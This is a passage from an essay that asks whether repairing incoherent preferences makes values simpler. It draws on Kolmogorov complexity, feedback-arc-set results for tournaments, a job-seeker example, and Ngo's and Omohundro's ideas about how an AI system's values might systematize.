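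By the same argument, a small repair can lengthen the description by as much as it can shorten it. The direction depends largely on where the inconsistency came from. Suppose someone ranks ten jobs by pay but slips on two pairs that are far apart in the ranking. The shortest description of her preferences is probably "by pay, except for these two pairs". The smallest repair will usually correct both slips and shorten the description by about 10 bits. Kozachinskiy and Vereshchagin mention earlier work that treats the simplest string within a given number of changes as the "denoised" version of the original.

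The job-seeker's cycle follows from her criteria and her two-out-of-three rule, not from slips, so reversing C ≻ A adds an exception to that rule. Once the dull but well-paid job E is on the list, the exception makes her values more complicated, unless she finds a new rule that gives the same ranking.

Some starting points can't be simplified by any small change. Posobin and Shen (2018), in *Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension*, compare two long strings of bits whose shortest descriptions are half as long as the strings. One is random in its first half and all zeros in its second. Turning the end of the random part into zeros changes about 1% of the string's bits and shortens the description by about 2% of the string's length. The other string comes from an error-correcting code. It can be reconstructed after any 1% change, so no such change makes it simpler.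 They also prove that changing 1% of the bits at random almost always makes a long string of this kind more complex. Repairs aren't random, but moods and accidents may change an agent's values at random, so the values could grow more complicated between repairs.

### Very disordered preferences

The bound allows much more simplification when a repair reverses many preferences. Arbitrary strict preferences among ten options take 45 bits to describe, while a ranking takes about 22. An agent whose preferences follow no pattern therefore loses about 23 bits of detail by becoming coherent, whichever ranking she adopts.

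A few reversals usually aren't enough to turn someone's pairwise preferences into a consistent ranking. Ten options can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, and about 1.4 million sets of preferences are within five reversals of each ranking. So at most about 5 trillion of the 35 trillion possible sets are within five reversals of some ranking, and at least 85% need six or more.

Erdős and Moon (1965), in *On Sets of Consistent Arcs in a Tournament*, used this kind of counting to show that, for long lists, some sets of preferences have no ranking that agrees with much more than half of them. No agent ever has to reverse more than half of her preferences, because each one agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse, so one of the two must fit at least half. *Dominant tournament families* (2020) reports Joel Spencer's stronger result that, for n options, the smallest repair always reverses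 fewer than half of the preferences, by a margin that grows at least in proportion to n^(3/2).

Fernandez de la Vega showed that nearly half is also typical. Diamond, Kon and Raphael (2024), in *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for the Feedback Arc Set Problem in Random Graphs*, restate the theorem as follows. If a coin toss decides each comparison, the probability that the smallest repair reverses at least

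N/2 − 1.73 × n^(3/2)

preferences approaches one as n grows. Since N grows roughly as n²/2, the subtracted term becomes negligible, and the share that she has to reverse approaches one half.

The theorem's formula isn't useful for ten options, where it gives a negative number. For shorter lists, Diamond and colleagues found, partly by chance, a formula that closely matches the averages from computer experiments by Kathrin Hanauer. For random comparisons of every pair among n options, it estimates the share reversed as ½ − ½√(ln n/(n − 1)). The last row of the table extrapolates well beyond Hanauer's data.

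| Options | Bits for arbitrary preferences | Bits for a ranking | Estimated share reversed by the smallest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 22 | 25% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,530 | 46% |

For ten options, the estimate is about 11 reversals. The worst case is 15, according to *Minimal number of arcs whose reversal yields a transitive tournament*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

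This is a large loss of detail, but it doesn't leave the agent with simple principles. If her preferences are random and her repair rule ignores the names of the options and breaks ties by lottery, she is equally likely to end up with any ranking, so describing the result usually takes nearly all of the 22 bits. The loss also happens only once, because a coherent ranking needs no further repair. New options then add detail, since placing an eleventh option in a ranking of ten takes about 3.5 more bits.

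Few agents are likely to be this disordered. A quarter of all sets of three options form cycles when preferences are random. Only one set in 18 forms a cycle under the job-seeker's rule, if her three criteria rank jobs independently. Cycles were rarer still in the largest language models that Mazeika and colleagues tested.

### What could make values simpler

One possible source of simplicity is a preference for it in the repair rule. Ngo's account includes this preference, and so does the reflective equilibrium model, which gave more than half its weight to systematicity and led the job-seeker to a single criterion. Minimal change doesn't include it. A preference for simplicity is compatible with minimal change if it only breaks ties between equally small repairs, but it is still an added assumption. It also wouldn't help with the job-seeker's original cycle, because "rank by pay", "rank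 by interest" and "rank by closeness" are about equally short.

Training may push an AI system towards simpler values whether or not the system prefers them. Ngo notes that neural networks are known to be biased towards simple solutions, a bias developers often strengthen by penalising large weights. He also notes that training changes a network gradually, which favours keeping its existing values.

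Limits on memory and computation could also simplify values. Omohundro says that a system might delete parts of its utility function that it doesn't expect to use if they take up a lot of space, though he thinks this unlikely. The commenter who saw no reason to switch to W suggests that an agent could delete a value that its other values always outweigh, since this would save effort without changing what the agent does. The commenter adds that someone who cares about Alice and Bob might find it easier to plan for people in general, and eventually forget that this was a shortcut. Ngo expects such limits to matter less for AI systems than for humans, whose brains are much smaller and learn from less data.

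None of this follows from minimal change either. Deleting an outvoted value reverses no preferences, so a measure that counts reversals permits the deletion but doesn't require it. The deletion may also matter later. If the job-seeker stops caring about the view from the office because it has never changed her choice, she will have no way to choose between two new jobs that differ only in their views.

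Institutions can simplify a person's values. Nguyen, in *Value Capture*, argues that people who adopt an institution's metrics as their own values gain clarity and coherence, but narrow what they care about to what is easy to measure and record on a large scale. If the job-seeker let a published salary table decide everything, her cycle would disappear. But simplifying her values would have made them coherent, which is the reverse of the claim that coherence leads to simplicity.

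The remaining possibility is that the job-seeker settles new cases by the criterion that decided her last repair. Ngo suggests that novel situations may trigger systematization, as when a politician thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. Suppose she repairs her first cycle in favour of pay and then ranks every new offer by pay. If her criteria rank jobs independently, interest and closeness both favour the lower-paid job in a quarter of all pairs, so she will override her old rule in about a quarter of her new comparisons. A smallest repair changes only enough to remove the cycles, so extending the criterion to new offers is an added assumption.

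New situations can narrow values as well as broaden them, which Ngo calls value concretization. His example is an AI system that learns to want resources, then trains only in settings where money is the sole resource, and ends up wanting just money. Here, too, the simplification comes from the training and the range of cases it covers.

Minimal change can preserve simplicity once something else has produced it. Suppose the job-seeker has already ranked nine jobs by pay, and compares a tenth with each of them by her two-out-of-three rule. Any cycle this creates must include the new job. If a repair reverses a preference between two old jobs, reversing one between the new job and an old one would do at least as well, so some smallest repair leaves the ranking of the nine untouched. But such a repair would also preserve an order with no pattern, and it places the tenth job as close as possible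 to where the two-out-of-three rule puts it, whatever that job pays.
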